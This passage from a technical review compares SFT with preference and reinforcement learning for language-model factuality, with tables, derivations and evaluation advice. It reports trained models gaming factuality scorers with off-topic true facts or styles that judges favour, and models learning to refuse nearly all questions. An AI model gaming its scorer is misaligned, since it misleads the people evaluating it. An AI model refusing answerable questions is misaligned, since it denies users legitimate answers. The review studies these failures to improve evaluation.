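| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

The combined reward weights support at 0.5, the checklist at 0.4 and relevance at 0.1. It improved all the measures in the table, but its gain in fully supported answers was less than a third of the support-only reward's. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the support-only reward cut the number of claims from 19.4 to 8.6.

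These losses seem to conflict with the Binary RAR results, where the reward also scored the whole answer as pass or fail but AlpacaEval scores were preserved. One likely reason is that Binary RAR penalises only contradictions, while the support-only reward also penalises any unsupported sentence, which gives the model more reason to leave things out.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) computes rewards from the model's internal activations and reports that the trained model alone hallucinates 10% less than the base model. To check for overcaution, the researchers counted the entities in answers that also had corrections inserted during writing. These answers averaged 59.1 entities, compared with 63.6 for the base model, so saying less could account for part of the reduction in hallucinations in that setup.

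### A supervised model that holds its own

*Only Say What You Know* reports an SFT method that beat online reinforcement learning. The supervised targets start with the model's own reasoning. VeriScore checks each step, and the researchers label it reliable or unreliable by its share of supported claims. GPT-5 then edits the model's answer to keep what the reliable steps support. On a sample of 1,000 answers, the editing raised factuality from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 judged that 96% of the edited answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer.

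The researchers ran the reinforcement learning baselines themselves, with the VeriScore reward and Binary RAR. This table gives the average $F_1@K$ score, multiplied by 100, over five sets of long-answer prompts. The third column shows a version of SFT that used the edited answers without the reliability labels.

| Model | Start | SFT, edited answers only | SFT, edited answers and labels | RL, VeriScore | RL, Binary RAR |
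|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | not reported | 63.2 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | not reported | 69.1 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 67.8 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The full SFT method beat both reinforcement learning runs on every model. Even without the labels, SFT on edited answers roughly matched reinforcement learning on the two models where the researchers tested it. This fits the earlier evidence that the choice of targets matters at least as much as the supervised loss.

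The Qwen3-8B result should be treated with caution because this Binary RAR run barely changed the model. Its score on biographies went from 39.9 to 40.1, whereas the average claim counts published by Chen, Asai and colleagues imply a rise from about 35 to 51 at $K=20$. The scorers and prompts differ, but a gap this large suggests that the new run did not reproduce the original effect. The Llama result is better evidence for SFT, since both reinforcement learning runs improved that model by more than 6 points and the full SFT method still won by 3.7 points.

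The supervised method also used GPT-5 as an editor, but the reinforcement learning runs did not. Much of its gain probably came from leaving things out. The researchers' complete method, which adds another training stage for the two smaller Qwen models, shortened answers by 56% to 63%.

In that further stage, the smaller model writes its own answers and learns to match a larger model's token probabilities on them. This stage raised the score by another 2.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. Training on fresh answers therefore does not require a factuality reward, though the gain here may come partly from the stronger teacher.

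### What online training costs

The most obvious drawback of online training is that it has to wait for answers to be scored. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by processing claims in parallel. With 4,000 prompts and four answers each, GRPO needed about 16,000 scores. Scoring the answers one at a time would take 22 days at two minutes each and 22 hours at five seconds each.

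DPO needed more scores in that experiment, about 40,000, but the researchers could compute them before training. GRPO used 32 GPUs for scoring, 32 for training and 8 for writing answers, while the SFT run used 8 in total. Chen, Asai and colleagues made scoring another two to four times faster by checking the whole answer at once instead of checking each claim separately.

Models also learn to earn reward without becoming more useful. In an early run by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model answered a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and many correct facts about immigration law. The model trained with their reward for precision and detail achieved the highest precision in the table, partly by making such loosely relevant statements.

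A binary reward does not prevent this by itself. Chen, Asai and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5, but the model remained sensitive to style and lost general quality. When they rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, the model wrote facts that were less relevant. When they used a factuality rating from 0 to 10, the model exploited the judge's bias toward certain styles.

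Extra reward terms can target particular exploits. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) rewards answers for relevance, for the share of claims that a judge considers verifiable, and for the share that are faithful to the model's reasoning. It judges relevance after removing claims in which the model has too little confidence, so an answer that loses its main point should score badly. But each added term gives the developer another weight to choose and another judge to check.

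Errors in the scorer can be just as damaging on short questions. When *TruthRL* replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based grader, the trained model answered 3.6% of CRAG questions incorrectly and essentially none correctly. It had learned to abstain on nearly everything, probably because the rule rejected too many correct answers. Judged by hallucination rate alone, it would be the best model in the study.

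The coefficient of the drift penalty also matters. In tests with Binary RAR, the model could earn reward with very short, uninformative answers when the coefficient was 0.001, but it stayed helpful at 0.003. Yet the main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 and kept its AlpacaEval score, so the right coefficient may depend on the model. Developers who tune it and choose when to stop training should tune the SFT baseline to a similar extent, including its learning rate, number of epochs and choice of targets.

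## When general preference training makes a model less factual than SFT

The preference pairs and rewards in the last two sections came mostly from factuality scorers. Most preference training instead rewards overall quality, as judged by people or another language model. Truth is one part of quality, and it is harder to check than fluency or detail. If judges favor detail and confidence but miss many errors, training can make the model state more falsehoods than the SFT model it started from.

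### How an unnoticed error earns reward

Suppose a rater gives an answer one point for every claim that looks true and takes off $L$ points for every claim they recognise as false. They recognise a share $d$ of the false ones. Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being true changes the score on average by

$$p+(1-p)\big[(1-d)-dL\big]=1-(1-p)\,d\,(1+L),$$

which is positive when

$$p>1-\frac{1}{d\,(1+L)}.$$

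If the rater catches every error, $d=1$ and the threshold is $L/(1+L)$, or 75% for a penalty of 3. With the same penalty, the threshold drops to 50% if the rater catches half the errors, and to zero if the rater catches only a quarter. At zero, the model gains by adding any claim that looks plausible, however unlikely it is to be true. The model also gains from confident wording if it makes errors harder to notice.

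Real raters don't count claims like this, but the example shows that a rater who penalizes a false claim three times as much as they reward a true one can still train a model to make things up.

### What raters reward

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much different errors affect people's ratings. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) for ten kinds of error. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. In a regression of quality on errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model fitted to such ratings would probably prefer a false answer to a refusal.

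The crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, with agreement scores of 0.64 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers showed a text next to the wrong prompt as an attention check, the crowdworkers marked it as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts in absolute terms. A bad general impression of a text seems to lower ratings of its accuracy, and a good impression may raise them.

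In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. The crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They estimated a higher rate for cautious texts than for ordinary ones, whereas the researchers estimated a lower rate. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

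Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality rating. This doesn't prove that raters reward assertiveness, because better texts may sound more assertive. The evidence that preference training makes models more assertive is even weaker. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating, but it differs from them in many other ways. A preference for complex language might even improve factuality, since Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in the more complex texts.

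Preference training can also make answers longer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the word "chattiness" for this growth in RLHF-trained models and for their heavy use of bullet points, bold text and emojis. Developers can limit this, as they did for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, by using a length-controlled form of DPO. Longer answers can be just as accurate, but in the FLAME experiment, DPO for helpfulness alone made biographies longer and less precise. In the study that introduced Binary RAR, a training run rewarded by a language-model judge also raised the hallucination rate on long answers, to 65.4%.

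### InstructGPT and its supervised baseline

InstructGPT is an early case in which preference training increased one kind of hallucination relative to SFT. Ouyang and colleagues used the word only for closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text or answering questions about it, so an invented birthday in reply to an open question didn't count. In closed-domain tasks, an answer counted as a hallucination if it contained information missing from the text, even if that information was true.

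OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of January 2022, gives the rates with all three model sizes combined:

| Model | Hallucination rate on closed-domain tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| SFT | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% |

The paper's text gives 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT, so the two publications differ slightly on the last row. By either figure, InstructGPT made up information more than twice as often as the SFT model. The paper's summary compares InstructGPT with GPT-3, so it reports that the rate fell by about half.

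Labellers nevertheless preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the largest SFT model 73.4% of the time. One reason is that they rarely saw the tasks on which InstructGPT did worse. Summarisation, closed question answering and extraction made up 8.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up 57%. If the test prompts had a similar mix, a 9.4-point rise in the hallucination rate on 8.7% of prompts would add a hallucination to fewer than one answer in a hundred. A general improvement in following instructions could easily outweigh that.

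The labellers' instructions also mattered. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled the reward model's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Most comparisons had only one labeller, so usually nobody else could catch an error that labeller missed.

The SFT model may have avoided some hallucinations by writing less. In a separate test, where models continued passages from the web, its outputs were the least preferred and fitted the passages worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that these outputs were very short or degenerate. If the model's summaries were also short, they had less room for made-up information.

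Whether the SFT model or the preference-trained model does better on TruthfulQA depends on the prompt. The paper reports how often trained classifiers judged each 175-billion-parameter model's answers to be true, and how often they judged them to be both true and informative. From those figures, one can work out how often the answers were true and informative, true but uninformative, or not true. In the second set of columns, the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain.

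| Model | Ordinary prompt: true and informative | False | True but uninformative | Cautious prompt: true and informative | False | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25.1% | 71.6% | 3.3% | 24.2% | 56.2% | 19.6% |
| SFT | 27.1% | 48.5% | 24.4% | 20.6% | 14.8% | 64.6% |
| PPO | 75.2% | 24.5% | 0.3% | 58.8% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| InstructGPT | 68.9% | 28.8% | 2.3% | 31.5% | 39.0% | 29.5% |

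Unlike the plain PPO model, InstructGPT was also trained on next-token prediction over pre-training text during PPO, which limited losses on other benchmarks. With the ordinary prompt, both models gave fewer false answers than SFT and far more answers that were both true and informative. With the cautious prompt, InstructGPT gave more than twice as many false answers as SFT, while plain PPO still did better than SFT on both measures. So preferences alone can't explain InstructGPT's poor result with the cautious prompt. The added pre-training text may have weakened its response to the prompt's instruction.

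John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, later argued that reinforcement learning should reduce fabrication. The closed-domain result does not clearly contradict him, because he was discussing facts recalled from memory and assumed that made-up answers earn low scores. In the closed-domain tasks, the facts were in the prompt, and nobody had told the raters who produced the training data to put accuracy first. The TruthfulQA result with the ordinary prompt fits his expectation better, although that benchmark tests common misconceptions more than gaps in knowledge.

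Raters may also push a model towards hedging. OpenAI told its labellers to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately. But InstructGPT still made things up, even when it hedged. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories, attributing one to "some experts", before adding that no hard evidence supported them.

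### Rewarding only correct solutions

A reward can also encourage guessing when no human rates the answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, whose answers a program can check. A correct answer to these solvable problems earned 1, while a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0, even though every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

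After this training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable maths word problems before training and only 8% afterwards. The researchers call this drop in refusals the hallucination tax. Kang and colleagues had found the same incentive to answer rather than abstain with PPO, and *TruthRL* had found it with GRPO, when those studies scored an abstention as a wrong answer.

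To counter it, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some training problems so that they had no answer, for instance by deleting a necessary number or making it vague. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing to answer them. The table shows results after ordinary reinforcement learning and after the same training with the replacements. The factual questions come from SelfAware, a set of questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

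| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

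For the three larger models, a small change to the data raised refusals above their earlier level. Scores on solvable problems mostly fell by 0 to 5 points. The larger drops on AMC 2023, a maths competition, are hard to interpret because the test has only 40 problems. The smallest model lost 10 points there even though it had barely learned to refuse, so at least some of those drops may be noise.

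The smallest model needed more unanswerable problems because it rarely refused at the start, so PPO had few refusals to reinforce. When 30% of its training problems were unanswerable, its average refusal rate on the unanswerable tests reached about 90%. Instruction-tuned models often learned to refuse within 50 training steps, while the untuned Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. But when half the training problems were unanswerable, accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

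The new reward changes what the model should do in a specific way. Let $q$ be the probability that a question has no answer, and $p$ the model's chance of solving it if it has one. Refusing earns $q$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)p$, so refusing is better when

$$q>\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem should refuse if its estimated probability that the problem is faulty, $q$, is above 47%. If its chance of solving the problem is only 20%, that threshold falls to 17%. But when the question is clearly answerable, $q$ is zero and a guess is never worse than a refusal, even if the model has almost no chance of being right. The remedy therefore rewards a model for recognising faulty questions, but still not for admitting that it doesn't know the answer to an answerable one.

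Shi and colleagues tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so, as with R-Tuning, the high refusal rates on factual questions could partly reflect a general tendency to refuse such questions. This weakens their claim that the transfer from maths to SelfAware shows the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge.

The training data also contains errors. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 samples of o3-mini's rewritten problems and judged about 87% of them correct. In the rest, the reward may have taught the model to refuse a problem it could solve. The study shows how reinforcement learning changed each starting model, but it has no SFT model trained on the same unanswerable problems with "I don't know" as the target, so it doesn't show whether imitation would have done better or worse.

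### Scores after each stage of an open model

Some developers release a checkpoint after each stage of training, so others can measure what general preference training did. *Tulu 3* (2024) established a widely copied recipe of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically verifiable rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applies this recipe to OLMo 2, and *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the same three kinds of training.

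*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tests OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, which was trained from Llama 3.1, on multiple-choice questions. The table also includes biography scores for OLMo 3 7B from *Stick to What You Know*.

| Model and test | Before SFT | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, TruthfulQA | 38% | 45% | 47% | 45% |
| OLMo 2, MMLU | 56% | 56% | 58% | 57% |
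| OLMo 2, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 68% | 77% | 77% | 76% |
| Tülu 3, TruthfulQA | 41% | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| Tülu 3, MMLU | 64% | 63% | 63% | 64% |
| Tülu 3, ARC-Challenge | 77% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| OLMo 3 7B, supported claims in biographies | – | 30.7% | 45.7% | 51.8% |

SFT produced the large changes in the multiple-choice scores. The later stages moved every score by two points or less, and one point on TruthfulQA is about eight of its 817 questions. The scores show no sign that DPO or reinforcement learning did much damage, but these tests probably wouldn't detect it, because a model that has to pick an option can't add doubtful details or refuse to answer.

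The biographies do leave room for added details, and their score rose by 21 points after SFT. General preference training can therefore coincide with a large gain in precision, though the FLAME and InstructGPT results might suggest otherwise. We can't tell from the three scores whether the later checkpoints recalled more, wrote less or left out more of what they were unsure about.

It is harder still to say what caused the gain, because a great deal changes from one stage to the next:

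| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B and 13B | About 939,000 prompts from existing instruction sets and synthetic data | Preference pairs that include answers sampled from development SFT models | Verifiable rewards |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | About 2.2 million examples from several sources, starting from the SFT model of the reasoning version | About 260,000 pairs, including multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models | About 105,000 prompts, verifiable rewards, a variant of GRPO without a drift penalty |

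The OLMo 3 details come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). OLMo 3's DPO stage introduced another loss, new answers and another model's judgements at the same time, so any of them could have caused the 15-point gain in that stage. The scores measure the net effect of a pipeline that people use, which is what someone choosing between the released checkpoints needs to know, but a developer can't tell from them which part to copy.

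*Fixing It in Post* (2025) separates the effects of supervised and preference data somewhat better. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three supervised datasets, then ran DPO on each resulting model with the same preference data. They report notable gains on TruthfulQA after DPO for the models trained on Tülu's supervised data and on SmolTalk, another public dataset. By contrast, the official Tülu 3 checkpoint dropped one point, although its supervised data is from the same family. The two evaluations may have prompted the models or scored their choices differently.

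Because the preference data stayed the same, the design also shows how much the supervised stage still matters after DPO. DPO raised the average score on general benchmarks from 62.6 to 64.3 for the model trained on Tülu's data and from 65.2 to 67.7 for the one trained on SmolTalk. The SmolTalk model scored higher before DPO than the Tülu model did after it. That average covers much more than factuality, but the same design with a long-answer factuality test could directly test when general preference training helps factuality and when it hurts.

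## Testing whether the difference is real

To find out whether preference-based training improves factuality more than supervised fine-tuning does, a developer can compare versions of the same model that differ in as few ways as possible.

### Six versions of one model

Suppose the developer has 4,000 prompts that ask for facts, a model that already follows instructions, and a factuality scorer. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the scorer grades all 32,000. These are the versions to compare:

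| Version | How to make it | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No change | – | – |
| Cautious prompt | Ask the starting model to omit or admit whatever it is unsure of | Starting model | How well the model can already tell what it doesn't know |
| SFT on all samples | Imitate all 32,000 answers | Starting model | Side effects of more training, with no information about accuracy |
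| Best-of-n SFT | Imitate the highest-scoring answer to each prompt | SFT on all samples | The benefit of choosing good answers to imitate |
| DPO | Train on pairs of the same 32,000 answers | Best-of-n SFT | The benefit of also learning from worse answers, plus the drift penalty |
| Online RL | Score new answers with the same scorer during training | DPO | The benefit of fresh answers, plus the change of algorithm |

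DPO and online RL each differ in two ways from the method they are compared with. To help separate the effects of these differences, an experiment could add two versions of best-of-n SFT, one with the drift penalty and one repeated on fresh samples.

SFT on all samples may look pointless, and in theory it nearly is. When the answers come from the model itself, the average push on its parameters is

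$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The model should therefore change little at first. If it ends up far from the starting model, something other than the scorer's information has changed it, such as many passes over the same answers. Tian and colleagues sampled their answers with worked examples in the prompt, so SFT on those answers also taught the format.

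The cautious prompt costs almost nothing, and, as with FLAME's biographies, trained models don't always beat a prompted one.

A results table needs a separate row for the supervised model, even when that model is only a step towards the final one. In the benchmark by Amatya and colleagues, FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 23.1% after reinforcement learning. Without the supervised result, the whole 18.5-point drop would seem to come from reinforcement learning. For the four methods with a separate supervised stage, the later stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and precision on long answers by less than three points. FactGRPO's later stage ran for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, so a full run might change more.

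### What to hold equal

All the trained versions should start from the same model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) recommends one that has had SFT but no reinforcement learning. Developers have tuned finished chat models to balance many benchmarks, so a gain on one benchmark may hide losses on others. Someone who plans to improve a finished chat model still has to start from that model, but should test the trained version on more benchmarks.

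The versions should also use the same scorer. In the Binary RAR comparison, Chen, Asai and colleagues graded the SFT and DPO data only with VeriScore, because an all-or-nothing score often gives every answer to a prompt the same grade. Prompts with tied grades give GRPO no training signal either, so one could still run best-of-eight SFT on the prompts where the grades differ.

Equalising the number of scored answers is harder. The reinforcement learning runs in that study could make up to four passes over the prompts with eight answers each time, giving up to 32 scored answers per prompt, while SFT and DPO had eight. A typical run of 256,000 scored answers would use 64 for each of the 4,000 prompts in our example, so best-of-n SFT should also choose from 64. In the earlier example of biographies that average 40% precision, the best of 64 would average about 63%, compared with 54% for the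 best of eight. The developer could instead stop online training after 32,000 answers, or eight per prompt, and ideally would report both comparisons.

The result may also depend on the total compute budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that SFT alone beats reinforcement learning alone at small budgets, because reinforcement learning starts with a plateau that SFT avoids. When the budget is divided among pre-training, SFT and reinforcement learning, the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls as the total grows. This is a mathematical model rather than an experiment on factuality, so it is mainly a reason to compare methods at more than one budget.

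Tuning effort is easy to overlook. *Features as Rewards* tried two learning rates for its SFT baseline, and the model trained with one of them often produced gibberish. The paper evaluated the other model on a single random seed and did not run the full evaluation on it. In one setting, that model beat the base model by 8 points but fell more than 15 points short of the reinforcement learning model. Some of that gap could be due to tuning or to the amount of data, since the paper considered it too expensive to build an SFT dataset as large as its reinforcement learning batches.

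Poor settings can harm reinforcement learning just as badly. When Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL after its supervised stage with the learning rate in the released code, the model refused about 98% of the time. With the paper's settings, including a learning rate ten times lower, it refused about 0.2% of the time. A fair comparison therefore requires a similar number of trial runs for each method, with settings chosen using prompts that are not in the final test.

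SFT data deserve the same attention. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain SFT on suitable data can match or beat reinforcement learning at generalising to new tasks, and attributes many of SFT's reported limits to the design of the data. The paper doesn't address factuality specifically, but the evidence on unfamiliar facts also suggests that the choice of data matters.

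### When omission looks like learning

Suppose the baseline model writes a biography with 20 claims, 12 of them true. Of the 10 claims it is most confident in, 8 are true, and of the other 10, 4 are. Deleting the less certain half raises precision from 60% to 80% without further training. A preference-trained model that writes 10 claims at 80% precision therefore does no better than the baseline with those claims deleted.

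The table adds an intermediate cut and a second trained model, both also invented:

| Answer | True | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, all 20 claims | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Baseline, 15 surest claims | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Baseline, 10 surest claims | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Trained model with 10 claims | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Trained model with 15 claims | 12 | 3 | 80% |

The two trained models have the same precision, but only the one with 15 claims beats the baseline at equal length. To make this comparison with real answers, one can rank the baseline's claims by confidence, cut each answer to the trained model's average number of claims, and score the remaining claims. Prompting the baseline for shorter answers is simpler but may change which facts it includes.

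Leaving out the right material is still a skill, and it removes the need for a separate filter, but the developer shouldn't describe the gain as better recall.

Tian and colleagues use a stricter standard. They call a result a "strict improvement" when the model makes more true claims and fewer false ones than the SFT model, which deletion alone can't achieve. A model can fail this standard and still be much better. Binary RAR's biographies narrowly failed it, but to match them by deletion, a filter would have to remove 16.4 claims per biography and lose only 0.2 true ones. The uncertainty measure UNIT uses is far too inaccurate for that, with a balanced accuracy of at most about 62%. Training therefore either taught the model to select claims very well or replaced some false claims with true ones. Selection is the likelier explanation, because the model did no better than before when it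 had to answer every short question.

Omission can be even harder to detect with short questions. KnowRL's published SimpleQA score excludes refusals. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released checkpoint on 500 questions, that score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, a gain close to the published one. But refusals also rose, from 10% to 93% of the questions, and right answers fell from nine to two.

### Using a second checker and people

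A model trained against a scorer can learn to exploit whatever the scorer misses. In their first FactGRPO run, which left out the relevance reward, Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model replied that it had no information about him and then listed true facts about garden designers. This response scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. If the final evaluation uses the same scorer, this behaviour will count as an improvement.

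The final test should therefore use a different checker, preferably with different evidence and a different judge, and also test relevance. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, FactGRPO went from slightly less precise than the starting model to significantly more precise. KnowRL was significantly worse than the starting model with both sources, so the evidence for KnowRL's loss is stronger than for FactGRPO's gain.

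Two automatic checkers can still make the same mistakes, so people should label a sample of claims from each model without knowing which one wrote them. Tian and colleagues' human evaluators found a smaller gain on medical questions than FActScore showed.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to use a small set of human labels to estimate a judge's error rates and build them into the significance test. For claims, let $a$ be the share of true claims that the checker accepts and $b$ the share of false ones. A model whose real precision is $p$ then gets a measured precision of

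$$m=ap+b(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{m-b}{a-b}.$$

Suppose two models both have a real precision of 60%, and the checker accepts 90% of their true claims. It accepts 20% of the baseline's false claims but 35% of the trained model's, perhaps because the trained model's false claims are vaguer. The measured scores are 62% and 68%, a 6-point gap with no real improvement. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns of this kind of bias when a judge is more accurate on some parts of the evaluation than on others. The developer should therefore estimate $a$ and $b$ separately for each model. With 80 false claims from each model, the difference between 20% and 35% would barely be statistically significant.

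### New topics and other abilities

The test should include new people and subjects, not just new questions about those in the training data. A model trained on ten scored biographies of one person may have learned which dates to give for that person, which tells us little about its answers on anyone else. The smaller gains in Tian and colleagues' cross-task test suggest that another kind of task is an even harder test.

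General tests can reveal declines that factuality scores don't measure. When Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME's 70-billion-parameter models, they reproduced the factuality gain, but the win rate against ordinary SFT and DPO was only 37.7%, compared with the published 51.2%. They had to use substitute reward models and a newer judge, so they can't tell why the result changed.

The tests should also include answerable questions, to detect over-refusal. To detect lost knowledge, they should include a round in which the model has to answer, as in the Binary RAR study.

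### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose the SFT baseline answers 60% of 1,000 questions wrongly and the preference-trained model 57%. If we treat the results as two independent samples, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{1000}+\frac{0.57\times0.43}{1000}}\approx0.022,$$

or 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 3-point gap, from −1.3 to 7.3 points. It includes zero, so this result alone doesn't establish an improvement.

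The samples aren't independent, though, because both models answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question instead. If the trained model corrects $b$ of the baseline's wrong answers and introduces $c$ new ones, the standard error over $n$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The same 3-point gap can then be convincing or not, depending on how often the models disagree:

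| | Errors removed | Errors added | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated | 258 | 228 | 2.2 points | −1.3 to 7.3 |
| Models usually agree | 90 | 60 | 1.2 points | 0.6 to 5.4 |

McNemar's test, which Amatya and colleagues used for short questions, compares the number of answers that changed from wrong to right with the number that changed from right to wrong. FactGRPO's reinforcement learning stage turned 38 TruthfulQA answers from wrong to right and 42 from right to wrong, so 80 grades changed but the number of correct answers fell by only four.

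Miller estimates that it takes about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time. However, his assumptions imply a variance of 1/12 for the paired difference, not the 1/9 he uses, which lowers the number to about 730. Both figures assume that the evaluator knows each model's exact probability of answering each question correctly. Under the same assumptions, the test needs about 3,600 questions if each model answers each question once, and about 1,000 if each model answers each question ten times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that such resampling reduces the noise in the models' answers but not the noise from the choice of questions.

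Running the evaluation twice on the same model is a good way to measure its noise. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, notes that the two scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this null test in its method. When Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice on 64 prompts, the results differed by 1.5 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 5.0. Their first, unpaired estimate of FactAlign's gain was 2.7 points, well within that range. They then scored both models together on 190 prompts and again found a gain of 2.7 points, but with an interval of 1.3 to 4.2, which excludes zero.

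A model's answers to questions about one topic tend to be right or wrong together, and so do the claims in one biography. In the first version of their paper, Tian and colleagues tested six questions about each of 50 medical conditions. If results on the same condition have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 questions carry as much information as $300/(1+5\times0.3)=120$ independent ones. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test.

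Resampling by topic accounts for this. A program draws 50 conditions at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and includes all of both models' answers for each condition drawn. It then recalculates the gap and repeats the process, say 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps gives the confidence interval.

Adding more questions doesn't remove errors that come from the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) included the choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt in the error estimate. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were roughly two to three times as wide. More data therefore makes the usual intervals narrower and more misleading.

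Testing many methods on many benchmarks also produces some significant results by chance. If there is no real effect in any of 20 independent comparisons, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Amatya and colleagues used Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard as the number of tests grows. Even so, the one significant gain they considered genuine, FactGRPO's 0.017 in relevance-filtered $F_1@K$ on biographies, was no longer significant when they raised $K$ from 20 to 23. It is safer to fix choices such as the value of $K$ before looking at the results.

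All these calculations treat the trained models as fixed, but repeating the training with another seed gives a different model. Suppose three SFT runs have hallucination rates of 59%, 60% and 61%, and three DPO runs have 55%, 56% and 60%. The averages again differ by 3 points, but with so few runs the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −3 to 9 points. A paired test on the best DPO run could easily be significant without showing that DPO is the better method. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so their significance tests compare particular models rather than methods.

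A difference that isn't significant may still be large. To claim that two methods perform equally well, a researcher should decide beforehand what range of differences is too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within it, as *A Calibrated Instrument* recommends. For FactGRPO's reinforcement learning stage on TruthfulQA, the 38 and 42 changed answers imply an interval from −2.6 to 1.7 points. That is good evidence against a loss of more than 3 points, but not against a loss of 2.

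### A checklist for published tables

1. Find the SFT row and what its targets were. If there is no SFT row, the gain can't be credited to preferences rather than to the extra training.
2. Look for best-of-n SFT with the same scorer, a similar number of scored answers and similar tuning.
3. Work out the average numbers of true and false claims. If the trained model's answers are shorter, compare them with the baseline's surest claims at the same length.
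4. For short questions, recover the right, wrong and abstained answers as shares of all questions, including refusals.
5. Check whether the training scorer also produced the final scores, and whether people labelled claims from both models.
6. Check that the test topics were absent from the training data.
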